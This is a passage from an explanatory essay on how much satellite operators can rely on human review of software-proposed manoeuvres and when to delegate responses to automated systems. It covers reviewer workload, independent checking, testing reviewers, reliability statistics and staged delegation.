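A second engineer's signature protects the spacecraft only if that engineer could have found a mistake. Lack of time is the simplest obstacle. Suppose software proposes 40 manoeuvres a day for a fleet, and each takes 15 minutes to check properly, or ten hours in total. A reviewer with six hours can check 24 and approve the other 16 unchecked, or spend nine minutes on each and check none properly, and the records would show 40 approvals in both cases.

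Lack of independent data is harder to spot. Suppose each of two engineers accepts a wrong diagnosis one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it one time in a hundred. If both read the same faulty sensor and make the same mistake, the second review doesn't lower the rate from one in ten. For onboard protection, ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal monitoring and control, for example by using different sensors. A team could apply the same principle by having the second engineer start from the telemetry without seeing the first engineer's conclusion.

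Reviewers may also see only the software's summary. If the summary is "Friction confirmed in wheel 2, switch to spare", the reviewer can check that the commands switch wheel 2 to the spare, but not whether there is any friction. The summary may omit the manoeuvre that actually raised the wheel's current.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, argue that operators must be able to trace the reasoning behind an automated decision, to check it and to ensure accountability. Their software adds to each alert the kind of disturbance the network probably detected and the reaction wheel it came from, which would give a reviewer something specific to look for in the telemetry. So far they have tested it only on artificial faults about as strong as the signal itself, and without operators. A faint fault, like the early errors of Sentinel-3A's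 thermistor, would be a harder test.

A manager can find out fairly easily whether reviewers are actually checking proposals. The system can record how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the telemetry. A year without a rejection is weak evidence of careless reviewing, because the proposals may all have been good. A better test is to include some wrong proposals in a simulation and count how many the reviewers catch.

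### How much to delegate

Halliwell argues in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, an August 2026 Space.com opinion piece, that satellite companies have little choice. About 16,000 satellites are active, and as many as 70,000 more could launch within five years. Even a mid-size fleet can get dozens of collision warnings a day, more than people can evaluate one by one. Waiting for a person to approve a response can also take hours because passes are short. Halliwell was chief technology officer of the satellite company SES and is now a partner at a firm that invests in space companies, so he knows the work and has a financial interest in the industry's growth.

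He would still have people set the rules, review anomalies and step in if something looks wrong. But the short contacts that slow approval also make it hard to step in. If a satellite responds wrongly just after a pass, nobody will know until the next one. Chiara Manfletti, chief executive of the space-traffic company Neuraspace, went further, saying at a conference that "we want to take the human out of the loop", according to The Space Report's *Artificial intelligence shows vast potential for tackling old space problems*.

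Science News' *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* argues that exploration requires AI to handle unpredictable situations, and that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to do so. AI is improving so fast that the second claim could soon be out of date, but the difficulty of testing a response to a rare fault will last longer.

If an automated response works 300 times in a row, a team can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. If the fault it handles occurs once every five years on each satellite, a fleet of 200 would see 300 cases in seven and a half years, while a single spacecraft would need 1,500 years. Collision warnings come every day, so companies can test automated responses to them much sooner. The owner of a single spacecraft must rely on simulations, which can leave out what matters, as Lewis's did. In a fleet, however, the same wrong response could go to all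 200 satellites before anyone notices.

An executive at ST Engineering iDirect, which makes satellite communications equipment, takes a position between the two. She told SpaceNews she expects companies to test each use repeatedly before letting ground and space networks run without a person. For a spacecraft, software could first propose commands for people to send, then send easily reversible ones itself, such as restarting a camera, long before it was allowed to disable a gyroscope.

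Delegation also means that an engineer takes responsibility earlier, when approving a stored response rather than an individual command. This leaves far more time to study the response, but the engineer doesn't know what the satellite will be doing when the software uses it, and is approving its use in situations nobody has seen yet. The approval should therefore state the conditions under which the software may act, who can withdraw the permission, and when the team will review it.
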